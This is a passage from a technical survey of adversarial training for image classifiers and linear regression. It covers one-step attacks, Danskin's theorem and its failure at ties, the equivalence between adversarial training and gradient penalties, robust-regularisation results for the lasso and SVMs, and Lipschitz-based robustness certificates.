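with α = 0.5. That value was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they tried no others. The mixture costs no extra passes, because the first pass over the unchanged images can supply the gradient for the weights along with the gradient for the pixels.

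If the inner search were exact, the clean term would add little. The attacker may choose δ = 0, so the worst loss in the ball is at least as high as the clean loss, and reducing it limits the clean loss too. But the one-step attack can overshoot and produce an image with a lower loss than the original, and training on that image alone does not limit the loss on the original. Keeping clean images in the batch guards against this but halves the weight on the perturbed images.

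An attacker can in principle perturb the values inside the network instead of its input. Szegedy and colleagues had found that training on perturbed hidden layers regularised best in a network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded. Goodfellow and colleagues found that networks with unbounded units learned to make their hidden values very large, so that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered. They concluded that perturbing the input is usually better.

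The update in step 5 treats the changed image as a constant, even though it depends on the weights through the input gradient. Writing x̃(θ) to show this dependence, the full derivative of the one-step loss has two terms:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}J(\theta,\tilde x(\theta),y)=\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\tilde x,y)+\left(\frac{\partial \tilde x}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_x J(\theta,\tilde x,y)$$

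For the sign step, the second term is zero almost everywhere. A small change to the weights alters the size of the gradient's entries but usually none of their signs, so the changed image does not change further. Where a sign does flip, the pixel jumps by 2ε and the derivative does not exist. Step 5 therefore follows the exact slope of the one-step loss between jumps and ignores the jumps. Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as a game in which the model cannot anticipate how the adversary will react to a change in the model's weights.

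They also tried attacks that change smoothly with the weights, either adding a scaled copy of the gradient to the input or rotating the input slightly towards the gradient, and backpropagated through the attack. The regularising effect was much weaker. They guessed that these examples are easier to classify. If so, the strength of the attack mattered more than backpropagating through it.

### The first experiments

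The 2014 experiments used maxout networks on MNIST at ε = 0.25. Training on the equal mixture cut the error on one-step examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise left it above 86%. The network's confidence was still high on the examples it misclassified, averaging 81.4%.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested each network on examples made for the other. The ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of the examples made for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the examples made for the ordinary one, a slightly higher rate than on examples computed from its own gradient. An attacker who knows a network's gradient should do at least as well as one who uses examples made for another network, so the one-step attack was already missing some damaging changes.

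On unaltered digits, adversarial training reduced the error from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 test images. Goodfellow and colleagues then widened the layers from 240 units to 1,600. The larger network's clean validation error levelled off early, so they used the error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training. The clean error averaged 0.782% over five runs, against 1.14% for the same network without adversarial training. This was the best published figure for methods that ignore how the pixels are arranged, although the difference from an earlier result of 0.79% was not statistically significant.

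Shaham and colleagues trained one network for each of the three norms. To build test sets, they attacked an ordinary baseline network with one-step perturbations in all three norms and kept the perturbed images it misclassified, 1,203 for MNIST and 1,712 for CIFAR-10. The baseline's accuracy on these sets is therefore zero.

| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, stored attacks | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, stored attacks |
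|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.09% | 0% | 90.79% | 0% |
| ℓ1 step | 99.16% | 33.83% | 91.11% | 56.31% |
| ℓ2 step | 99.28% | 76.55% | 91.04% | 59.92% |
| ℓ∞ step | 99.33% | 79.96% | 91.36% | 65.01% |

The ℓ∞ step did best on every measure, and all three slightly raised clean accuracy. However, the stored examples are an easy test because they were the baseline's failures, and a second network trained normally would also get some of them right. The comparison did not include such a network, so it is unclear how much of the 80% or 65% comes from adversarial training.

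Shaham and colleagues also generated new attacks on each network using its own gradient, and the adversarially trained networks resisted them better over a range of budgets. But these attacks took only one step, as did those of Goodfellow and colleagues. Mądry and colleagues pointed to a result of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, which cannot reflect real robustness because ε is well above its natural ceiling of 0.5. Later multi-step attacks broke many networks trained this way. The early experiments are good evidence that one-step training lowers the one-step loss, which it optimises, but they don't show whether it also lowers the worst-case loss.

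### Danskin's theorem

For a single image, let g(θ, δ) be the loss at weights θ and perturbation δ, and let φ(θ) be its maximum over δ in the perturbation set S. Robust training is meant to lower φ. Because φ is defined by a maximisation, it isn't obvious how to differentiate it, or that its gradient is related to the gradient of g with respect to θ at the perturbation that maximises the loss.

The usual justification is a theorem that John Danskin published in 1966. Suppose that S is compact (for a ball, this means that it includes its boundary), that g is differentiable in θ for every δ, and that this gradient is continuous in θ and δ together. Then φ has a slope in every direction h, given by

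$$\varphi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta^*\in S^*(\theta)}\ h\cdot\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*)$$

where S*(θ) is the set of all perturbations that attain the maximum at θ. If there is only one maximiser, φ is differentiable at θ and its gradient is ∇θ g(θ, δ*). The optimiser can then find the worst change, hold it constant and differentiate as usual. The second term in the derivative above, which the sign step removes by accident, would have vanished anyway.

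We can check this with logistic regression by differentiating the exact formula for its worst-case loss. Where no weight is zero, the result equals the ordinary gradient evaluated at the changed input, which is why the hand-worked update above lowered the worst-case loss.

Holding δ* constant still gives the correct gradient of φ at θ, provided φ and g(·, δ*) are both differentiable there. The difference φ(θ′) − g(θ′, δ*) is never negative, because φ is the maximum, and it equals zero at θ′ = θ. It therefore has a minimum at θ, so the two gradients must be equal. The maximiser doesn't have to be unique. Economists call this result the envelope theorem, and *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) gives a version for several parameters, following Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal.

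### When several changes are equally bad

Mądry and colleagues stated a stronger result as a corollary of Danskin's theorem. They claimed that if δ̄ is any maximiser and ∇θ g(θ, δ̄) is not zero, then −∇θ g(θ, δ̄) is a descent direction for φ, so a small enough step along it lowers the worst-case loss. This can fail when different maximisers give different gradients.

Take two weights and a single perturbation δ between −1 and 1, with

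$$g(\theta,\delta)=\theta_1+2\delta\theta_2,\qquad \varphi(\theta)=\theta_1+2|\theta_2|$$

At θ = (0, 0) every δ gives the same value, so every δ is a maximiser. Suppose the search returns δ = 1. The gradient at δ = 1 is (1, 2), and a step of size η against it leads to (−η, −2η). The value at δ = 1 falls to −5η, but the value at δ = −1 rises to 3η, so the maximum increases however small the learning rate is. A step along (−1, 0) would have lowered the maximum to −η.

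In their proof, Mądry and colleagues applied Danskin's formula to the direction +∇θ g(θ, δ̄), found that φ rises along it, and wrongly concluded that φ falls in the opposite direction. This would follow if φ were differentiable, but the slopes in Danskin's formula are one-sided, and at a kink a function can rise in both directions. In the example, φ rises at rate 5 along (1, 2) and at rate 3 along (−1, −2). A direction is certain to lower φ only if it lowers the loss at every maximiser.

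Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues published a counterexample to the corollary in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023). One of them, Volkan Cevher, teaches a simpler one in the lecture course *Mathematics of Data* (2023). The maximum of xδ over the same interval is |x|. At x = 0, the step given by the maximiser δ = 1 is towards −1, which raises the maximum. This refutes the corollary, although no step could have lowered |x|, because x = 0 is already its minimum. The two-weight example shows a more serious failure, in which a good direction exists but the update doesn't follow it.

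It is harder to say how often this happens in training. By Danskin's theorem, φ cannot change arbitrarily fast near any θ, and such functions are differentiable except on a set of measure zero. The corollary therefore holds at almost every θ, and randomly chosen weights would have probability zero of being an exception. Mądry and colleagues used the same reasoning to disregard the kinks that ReLU units create in the loss.

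But training doesn't choose weights at random. It tends to lower the highest peak until another peak is equally high, which is where φ has a kink. A step from weights near a kink can also raise φ. At θ = (0, 0.01) in the example, δ = 1 is the only maximiser and its gradient is correct, yet the step lowers φ only if the learning rate is below about 0.013. With a larger learning rate, δ = −1 becomes the maximiser and the maximum rises.

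Near-ties seem to be common. In the slides for a seminar talk, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher compared perturbations found from different starting points on the same image. The perturbations stayed well apart while their losses clustered around one value, much as in the experiments with 100,000 restarts by Mądry and colleagues. In the heading, Cevher describes optimised perturbations as typically not unique. The plots show nearly equal losses at different points rather than exact ties, but with a realistic learning rate the difference may not matter.

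### Combining several maximisers

Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which runs the inner search several times and combines the resulting gradients. The best combination is their shortest weighted average, with non-negative weights that sum to one. In the example, the gradients at δ = 1 and δ = −1 are (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their shortest average is (1, 0), so DDi moves along (−1, 0), which lowers the loss at both points. If the shortest average is zero, no direction lowers every peak at once. The guarantee depends on finding the maximisers that matter, and each additional one requires another search and another gradient with respect to the model's weights.

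On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that robustness rose faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and that training was more stable. These networks had smooth units and no batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values using their mean and variance over the batch. This makes the loss on one image depend on the others in the batch, a case the theory doesn't cover. PGD training still gave better results for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, the kind people use in practice, and Latorre and colleagues acknowledge that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher says in a lecture that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

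The two-weight example suggests part of the reason. Suppose training starts at (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1, and the search returns δ = 1 whenever there is a tie.

| Step | Weights, one maximiser | φ, one maximiser | φ, moving along (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (−0.1, −0.2) | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 2 | (−0.2, 0) | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | (−0.3, −0.2) | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| 4 | (−0.4, 0) | −0.4 | −0.4 |

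Every other step raises the worst-case loss, but the next step lowers it by more, and after each pair of steps the two methods have the same loss. The two alternating gradients average to (1, 0), which DDi computes directly. Most optimisers average gradients over recent steps, which would smooth out much of the zigzag. Batches also help, since a direction that is bad for one image can be good for the rest.

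Theory supports this when g is convex in θ. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses the convex form of Danskin's theorem, which states that the gradient at any single maximiser is a subgradient of φ, the slope of a plane that touches φ at θ and never rises above it. Subgradient steps can increase φ, but if they are short enough they bring the weights closer to the minimum. A deep network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the argument is only an analogy in that case.

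A later test of DDi was unfavourable. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) applied it to classifiers of film reviews and attacked them with DeepWordBug, which misspells words. The DDi network kept 66.7% accuracy, against 59.1% for a network with ordinary training and normalised gradients. Both networks were so overconfident that their probabilities gave little guidance for the attack. Dividing the scores by a constant corrects the overconfidence without changing any prediction. Attacks found on the rescaled networks cut the accuracy of the originals to 22.9% and 21.1% respectively, a difference well within the variation between runs. A PGD-trained network ended at 25.7%. The test used text rather than images and doesn't affect the counterexample, but it provides no evidence that better descent directions produce a more robust classifier.

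Some of the same researchers later questioned the inner problem itself. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) trace several failures of adversarial training to its zero-sum form, in which attacker and defender use the same loss. Cevher's lecture gives an example in which one change to a picture of a dog gives the dog class a probability of 0.49 and the cat class 0.51, while another gives dog 0.26 and three other classes 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first causes a mistake, but the second has the higher cross-entropy, 1.35 against 0.71, so an exact maximiser would choose it. Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker try each wrong class in turn and maximise its score minus the right class's score.

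On CIFAR-10, the lecture reports that PGD-10 training peaked at 46.7% accuracy against a 10-step attack but fell to 39.9% by the end. The new method peaked at 45.7% and ended at 45.4%. At their best, the two were nearly equal under a stronger self-tuning attack (44.4% and 44.3%), so the new method helped mostly by avoiding the late decline. It requires a lot of computation, because with ten classes it runs nine searches per image.

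### When the maximiser is only approximate

Danskin's theorem applies to exact maximisers, which one-step training rarely finds. With a small enough learning rate, the weight update is guaranteed only to lower the average loss on the batch of changed images just computed.

Mądry and colleagues tried to extend the theorem to searches that end on a local peak. They restricted the attacker to a smaller set S′ in which that peak is the highest point, then applied the theorem to S′. The update makes progress against this weaker attacker, subject to the same problem with ties. The argument gives almost no guarantee for FGSM, because the image FGSM returns need not be a local peak. S′ may have to shrink to that single image, which leaves only the modest guarantee above.

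A more useful condition comes from comparing gradients. Suppose that the maximiser δ* is unique and that ∇θ g changes by at most L per unit of distance in δ. The update computed at an approximate solution δ̂ lowers φ, for a small enough learning rate, whenever

$$L\,\|\hat\delta-\delta^*\|<\|\nabla\varphi(\theta)\|$$

The error in the computed gradient is then smaller than the length of the true gradient, so the angle between the two gradients is under 90 degrees. The condition becomes harder for the attack to meet as training succeeds, because ∇φ shrinks near a minimum. It also depends on the distance between δ̂ and δ*, whereas the error bounds for the one-step attack apply to the loss. A perturbation can come close to the maximum loss and still be far from the maximiser. For example, Mądry and colleagues found peaks that were nearly at right angles to one another, about as far apart as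 random points in the ball.

When this condition fails, the update can do nothing or increase the worst-case loss. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) makes this point for losses with kinks, where a more general version of Danskin's theorem still requires at least one optimal perturbation. Consider the loss max(0, θδ) at θ = 1, with δ again between −1 and 1. The worst perturbation is δ = 1, which gives a loss of 1 and a gradient of 1 in θ. A search that starts at δ = −1 stays there because the loss around that point is flat at zero. The gradient in θ is also zero there, so training stops even though the worst-case loss is still 1. With the loss θδ, which has no kink, the same wrong perturbation would give a gradient of −1, and the update would increase the worst-case loss.

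Most researchers have relied on experience instead. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that the theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact search, but uses the method because it works. Mądry and colleagues cited the steady fall in adversarial loss during PGD training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as evidence that they were solving the robust problem. But they plotted the loss their own attack found, so the curves would also fall if the attack were getting worse at finding the maximum.

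The worst-case loss is at most the one-step loss plus 2γ, where γ is the largest error of the loss's first-order expansion within the perturbation ball. Each update aims to reduce the one-step loss but does not constrain γ. If γ grows faster than the one-step loss falls, the worst-case loss can rise even as the training curve improves.

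## What one-step training does to local stability

A network is locally stable at an image if its loss changes little anywhere in the perturbation set. One-step training improves local stability mainly by shrinking the input gradient, because to first order it adds a penalty on that gradient to the ordinary loss. Worst-case training is exactly equivalent to adding a penalty for several linear models, but for a deep network the equivalence holds only while the loss stays close to its first-order approximation, which a small gradient at the training image does not guarantee.

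### The gradient penalty

To first order, the step that most increases the loss J within a ball of radius ε raises it by ε times the dual norm of the input gradient g. For the ℓ∞ ball, the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, so one-step ℓ∞ training approximately minimises J + ε‖g‖₁. If half of each batch is clean, as in the mixture that Goodfellow and colleagues used, the penalty has half the weight. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this half-weight result for every norm.

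Suppose the gradient at a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ1 norm of 5. At ε = 8/255, the penalty is 5 × 0.0314, or about 0.16. A rise of 0.16 in the cross-entropy loss multiplies the probability of the correct class by 0.85, so a probability of 90% would fall to 77%. To keep the first-order rise below 0.05, training would have to reduce the gradient's ℓ1 norm to below 1.6.

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived the penalty for every ℓp ball. They found the ℓ1 penalty unnatural because it treats some gradient directions differently from others, and the penalty for ℓ1 attacks unappealing because it acts only on the gradient's largest entry. They preferred the ℓ2 penalty, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trace to double backpropagation, proposed by Drucker and LeCun in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data.

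The next term of the expansion shows where the one-step loss departs from the penalty. With s for the vector of gradient signs and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values,

$$J(x+\varepsilon s)\approx J+\varepsilon\|g\|_1+\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\,s^{\top}Hs$$

For the ℓ2 step, Lyu and colleagues replaced H with the outer product of the gradient with itself, which turns the last term into ½ε²‖g‖₂², a further penalty on the gradient. This ignores the curvature of the predicted probability. In general the curvature term can be negative, so a network can also lower its one-step loss by making the loss bend downwards along the sign direction, which does not lower the peak that the attack steps over.

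### Why the weight update follows the penalty

Differentiating the penalty ε‖g‖₁ with respect to the weights requires mixed second derivatives, because g is already a derivative. One-step training avoids computing them by treating the changed image as a constant and backpropagating once more. The resulting gradient is still correct to first order in ε.

Let M be the matrix of mixed derivatives, whose entries give the rate at which each weight's gradient changes as each pixel value increases. Where no entry of g is zero, the derivative of ‖g‖₁ with respect to g is s, so the chain rule gives

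$$\nabla_\theta\left(\varepsilon\|g\|_1\right)=\varepsilon Ms$$

Now expand the gradient that one-step training uses, with the perturbation εs held fixed:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta,x+\varepsilon s)=\nabla_\theta J(\theta,x)+\varepsilon Ms+O(\varepsilon^2)=\nabla_\theta\left(J+\varepsilon\|g\|_1\right)+O(\varepsilon^2)$$

To first order, moving the image by εs changes the weight gradient by the same amount as adding the penalty would. In the earlier logistic regression example with ε = 0.1, the gradient from the one-step image is 0.011 from the gradient of the penalised loss, while the clean gradient is 0.041 from it. Halving ε reduces the first distance to about a quarter of its value, which matches the formula.

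The argument works for the other norms too, because the derivative of a dual norm is the best step of length one. Unlike the sign step, the ℓ2 step rotates as the weights change, but the change in the step is perpendicular to g, so ignoring it adds only another error of order ε².

Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, used the same identity to train on an explicit penalty cheaply. They move the image a small distance φ along the sign direction, subtract the clean weight gradient from the new one, and divide by φ. For a penalty of strength λ, the full update direction is

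$$\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{\varphi}\right)\nabla_\theta J(\theta,x)+\frac{\lambda}{\varphi}\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta,x+\varphi s)$$

Training only on changed images corresponds to λ = φ = ε, and training on an equal mixture of clean and changed images corresponds to λ = ε/2 with φ = ε. Setting λ and φ separately allows a strong penalty with a small change to the image. With λ = 0.05 and φ = 0.01, the gradient on the clean image has weight −4 and the gradient on the changed image has weight 5, which no mixture of clean and changed images can reproduce. The small φ also keeps the update close to the true gradient of the penalty.

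On MNIST, using networks with three hidden layers, Ororbia and colleagues found that gradient penalties beat ordinary L1 and L2 weight penalties on both the original and the altered digits. Their attacks also took a single step, so the comparison doesn't test the worst case. By Danskin's theorem, holding the perturbation fixed gives the exact gradient when the attack is exact. Ororbia and colleagues argued that it is still an approximation because the worst change usually lies on the boundary of the ball, but the theorem covers maximisers on the boundary too.

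### How closely attack and penalty agree on real networks

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the equivalence on CIFAR-10. They trained many copies of one small convolutional network, some with ℓ1 or ℓ2 gradient penalties, some on mixtures of clean images and one-step ℓ∞ or ℓ2 adversarial examples, and some with seven-step PGD. Across a range of penalty strengths, one-step ℓ∞ training and the ℓ1 penalty gave nearly the same average gradient size, accuracy and vulnerability to PGD. One-step ℓ2 training and the ℓ2 penalty also nearly matched each other on these measures. PGD training gave the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as the one-step methods.

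The choice of norm also mattered less than the theory suggests. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the gradient stayed nearly proportional across all the networks, so penalising either one reduced both. One would expect this if the gradient's entries behave like uncorrelated random numbers of similar size.

These results support the first-order theory, but the attack budget was only 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 of the 255 levels. The usual budget of 8/255 is more than six times as large, and because the bound on the neglected terms grows with the square of the budget, it is about 39 times as large. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether one-step and multi-step training remain interchangeable at 8/255.

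In the same experiments, the average gradient norm fell on the training images during training but rose on the test images. Training past the minimum loss could add a little clean accuracy, but it badly damaged robustness. The penalty acts only at the images in the batch, so a network can have small gradients there and large ones at images it wasn't trained on.

### Exact equivalences in linear models

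Robust optimisation had yielded regularisation penalties long before anyone applied it to deep networks. The 2010 survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* covers three such results, for ridge-type regression, the lasso and support vector machines. Shaham and colleagues cited the same three results, none of which requires a Taylor expansion, to motivate their training method.

The lasso is a form of linear regression with an ℓ1 penalty on the coefficients, which tends to set many of them to zero. Let X hold the data, with one row per example and one column per feature, and let β be the coefficients and y the targets. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, considered an adversary who may add to each column a vector of Euclidean length at most c, and proved that

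$$\max_{\Delta}\ \|y-(X+\Delta)\beta\|_2=\|y-X\beta\|_2+c\|\beta\|_1$$

Disturbing column j moves the vector of predictions by a distance of at most c|βⱼ|, so by the triangle inequality the error can grow by at most c‖β‖₁. The adversary reaches this bound by pointing every disturbance along the current vector of errors, with signs that make the effects add up. If the errors are (3, 4), which have length 5, the coefficients are (2, −1) and c = 0.1, the adversary adds (−0.06, −0.08) to the first column and (0.06, 0.08) to the second. The errors become (3.18, 4.24), whose length is 5.3, or 5 + 0.1 × 3. The usual lasso squares the error, which produces the same set of solutions at different penalty strengths.

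If the limit instead applies to the combined size of all the disturbances, measured as the square root of the sum of their squared entries, the penalty becomes c‖β‖₂, which is the ridge regression penalty without the square. The adversary must now divide one budget among the features, and the penalty no longer favours coefficients of exactly zero.

A support vector machine is a linear classifier that minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), plus a penalty on the norm of its weights w. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) let an adversary move the training examples by a total Euclidean distance of at most c. If no linear classifier separates the two classes, the worst-case total hinge loss equals the total for the unmoved examples plus c‖w‖₂. At least one example is then on the wrong side of the boundary, and moving it by the full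 distance c can raise the loss by c‖w‖₂. Dividing the distance among several examples cannot raise the loss further, because moving an example by one unit raises its hinge loss by at most ‖w‖₂.

Adversarial training gives each example its own budget instead. With m examples, the total movement can then be m times as large, and Xu and colleagues considered this kind of uncertainty set too conservative for ordinary noise. Separate budgets also break most of the exact equivalences between robust and penalised regression. If the loss is the sum of absolute errors, an ℓ∞ budget of ε per example raises every error by ε‖β‖₁, so the worst case is still the ordinary loss plus a penalty. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (Bertsimas and Copenhaver, 2014) proves that, among ℓp losses, the equivalence is exact only for the sum of absolute errors and for the largest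 error. For the others, the penalty gives only an upper bound. The paper also shows, more generally, that when the equivalence fails, the two problems may have no solution in common at any penalty strength.

| Loss | What the adversary may move | Worst-case objective |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the error vector | Each feature column, by up to c | Loss + c‖β‖₁ |
| Length of the error vector | All entries, by up to c together | Loss + c‖β‖₂ |
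| Hinge loss, classes not separable | All examples, by up to c together | Loss + c‖w‖₂ |
| Sum of absolute errors, m examples | Each example, by up to ε in ℓ∞ | Loss + mε‖β‖₁ |
| Mean squared error | Each example, by up to ε in ℓ∞ | Mean of (absolute error + ε‖β‖₁)² |

### Squared error and recent theory

The last row of the table is adversarial training proper, and Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, studied it in detail. Expanding the square for an example with error r gives

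$$\left(|r|+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_1\right)^2=r^2+2\varepsilon|r|\,\|\beta\|_1+\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_1^2$$

The middle term multiplies the penalty by the example's error, so the penalty weakens as the model fits that example better.

Adversarial training and the lasso give different solutions when there are more coefficients than examples. For a single example with features (2, 1) and target 2, the coefficients (1, 0) have the smallest ℓ1 norm of any exact fit. Reducing the first coefficient by a small amount a raises the error by 2a and lowers the attack term by only εa, so adversarial training keeps the exact fit for every ε below 2. The lasso shrinks the coefficient to 1 − λ/8 for any small penalty strength λ, so it never fits the example exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that, in general, adversarial training selects the exact fit with the smallest dual norm when ε is below a threshold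 that depends on the data. Above a second threshold, all the coefficients are zero.

Between these extremes, the methods can give similar results. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten features, the coefficients from ℓ∞ adversarial training followed almost the same path as the lasso's as the budget varied. One practical advantage of adversarial training is that the best budget does not depend on the variance of the noise in the targets, because the middle term above already grows with the errors. To get the best guarantees from the lasso, the user must know that variance.

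Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, connected shared and individual budgets. For a given p ≥ 2, their adversary can give each example i its own budget tᵢ, as long as the average of the tᵢᵖ is at most εᵖ. At p = 2, the adversary concentrates on the examples with the largest errors, and the worst-case mean squared error is (RMSE + ε‖β‖₁)², where RMSE is the root-mean-square error. Minimising this is equivalent to the square-root lasso, which also needs no knowledge of the noise. As p grows, the budgets become more equal, and in the limit every example gets ε. With two errors of 0 and 2, ‖β‖₁ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the worst-case mean squared error is 3.66 for the shared budget (p = 2) and 3.25 for the individual ones (the limit). They proved that the same error rates hold across the whole family.

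Other recent work follows the training process rather than its end point. For ℓ2 attacks on Gaussian data, *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) gives the adversarial loss as

$$R_{\text{adv}}=R+\varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\|\beta\|_2\sqrt{2R}+\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_2^2$$

where R is half the mean squared error. Let q be the ratio of ‖β‖₂ to √(2R), the typical size of an error. Differentiating gives

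$$\nabla R_{\text{adv}}=\left(1+0.80\,\varepsilon q\right)\nabla R+\left(\frac{0.80\,\varepsilon}{q}+\varepsilon^2\right)\beta$$

This is the gradient of ridge regression with an adjusted learning rate and penalty, both of which change during training. At ε = 0.1, a poorly fitted model with q = 1 has a ridge coefficient of 0.09 and a learning rate 8% above normal. Once the errors shrink enough that q = 10, the ridge coefficient is 0.018 and the learning rate is 80% above normal. In the paper's simulations with noiseless targets, q converged.

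For classification, *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) analyses logistic regression with the attack's term inside the loss. The proofs compare the trained weights with a growing multiple v of a fixed direction u. The examples that matter most have the same margin after the attack, m = x·u − c‖u‖₁, where c is the budget. If m is positive, the loss on each of these examples falls roughly as e^(−mv) along u. The attack's contribution to the loss therefore vanishes as the weights grow, but the attack still influences their direction.

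### Penalising only some directions

A ball contains changes in every direction, including many that never occur in real images. The manifold tangent classifier, which Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues introduced in 2011, assumes that the data lie near a curved surface of low dimension. At each training point it estimates the directions that run along the surface, and penalises the network's sensitivity to those alone:

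$$J(\theta,x,y)+\beta\sum_{u}\left(u\cdot\nabla_x o(x)\right)^2$$

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, o(x) is the network's output, and u runs over a basis of the tangent directions.

Shaham and colleagues used robust optimisation to derive a method closely related to the manifold tangent classifier. They took the uncertainty set to be the part of an ℓ2 ball that lies on the data manifold and linearised the loss. The step that most increases the linearised loss is the gradient's projection onto the tangent directions, rescaled to length ε. To first order, this step raises the loss by ε times the length of the projection. The manifold tangent classifier penalises the square of a similar quantity, computed from the output instead of the loss.

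Restricting the penalty to directions along the data surface would make a poor defence if Tanay and Griffin are right that classifiers are most fragile in directions along which the data hardly vary. Suppose the gradient is (3, 4) and only the first direction runs along the surface. The tangent penalty uses only the component of length 3, but an attacker with the full ℓ2 ball gains 5ε. If training reduced the first entry to zero without changing the second, the tangent penalty would be zero, but the attacker would still gain 4ε.

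### What a small gradient leaves open

The gradient describes the loss only in an infinitesimal neighbourhood of the image. It can also be small because the network is very confident, even if the network isn't robust. For example, suppose a classifier gives a single input x the score kx, and the input x = 0.1 has the label +1. An attacker with a budget of 0.12 can move the input to −0.02, which is on the wrong side of the boundary whatever the value of k.

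| k | Loss at x | Slope at x | First-order prediction after attack | True loss after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.313 | 2.69 | 0.636 | 0.798 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.0045 | 0.0006 | 2.127 |

Multiplying the score by ten leaves every decision unchanged but cuts the slope of the loss by a factor of about 600. A gradient penalty would strongly favour the rescaled classifier, although the same attack fools both classifiers and raises the rescaled one's loss more. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also point out that rescaling a network's weights changes the cross-entropy without changing the network's decisions.

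The local-linearity bound of Qin and colleagues closes this gap by capping the loss anywhere in the ball at J + ε‖g‖₁ + γ, where γ is the largest error of the first-order expansion. In the table, γ is 0.16 for k = 10 and 2.13 for k = 100, so using the bound, we would correctly reject the confident classifier. Suppose the image whose gradient has an ℓ1 norm of 5 has a clean loss of 0.1. If γ is also 0.1, the loss stays below 0.36 throughout the ball, and the correct class keeps at least 70% of the probability. If γ is 10, the bound is too high to rule out misclassification. Qin and colleagues therefore trained networks to reduce both γ and the first-order change. Their search could underestimate γ, so they could use the bound to guide training but not to certify the result.

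Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described the same gap in terms of curvature. Let the loss be quadratic near the image, let ν be its largest second derivative in any direction, and let c be the rise in loss that causes a mistake. A perturbation of Euclidean length r raises the loss by at most ‖g‖₂r + ½νr², so an attacker needs

$$r\ \ge\ \frac{\sqrt{\|g\|_2^2+2\nu c}-\|g\|_2}{\nu}$$

Replacing ‖g‖₂ with the gradient's component along the most curved direction gives an upper limit on the distance the attacker needs to move, since the attacker can always move in that direction. In the earlier example, with c = 1, ν = 4 and a gradient of length 1, removing the curvature doubled the lower limit from 0.5 to 1. Removing the gradient but keeping the curvature raises it to 0.71, so training that shrinks only the gradient achieves less than half that increase.

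Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then penalised curvature directly. They computed the input gradient at the image and again a short distance along the sign direction, and penalised the squared difference. Squaring penalises both upward and downward bending, whereas the one-step loss rewards downward bending. Their networks became much more robust to multi-step attacks without training on any adversarial examples, which is good evidence that low curvature helps cause robustness and is not just a side effect of it.

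A guarantee needs a limit on the gradient across a whole region. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal guarantees on the robustness of a classifier against adversarial manipulation*, used the gap between the score of the predicted class and the score of each rival class j. Let L_j be the largest dual norm that the gradient of this gap reaches within distance R of the image. This number is a local Lipschitz constant, meaning that moving the input by a distance r inside the region changes the gap by at most L_j r. The prediction therefore cannot change for any perturbation smaller than

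$$\min\left\{R,\ \min_{j}\frac{\text{gap}_j(x)}{L_j}\right\}$$

In the one-input example, the ratio is kx/k = 0.1 for every k, which is the exact distance to the boundary. Using scores instead of confidence therefore removes the false security that confidence gave. For an image with a score gap of 3, L_j would have to stay below about 96 over the whole ball for the ratio to exceed ε = 8/255.

L_j is hard to compute. Hein and Andriushchenko bounded it for kernel methods, which compare an input with stored examples, and for networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, multiplying the bounds for each layer gives a valid bound, but it quickly becomes too loose to be useful. Ten layers that can each double a distance give a factor of 1,024, even if no input to the network produces that much stretching. Hein and Andriushchenko also proposed a cross-Lipschitz penalty, which reduces the differences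 between the classes' score gradients at the training points. This encourages a large certified distance but does not control the gradient between those points. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the penalty at high strengths gave a much worse trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability than the loss-gradient penalties did.

### Virtual adversarial training

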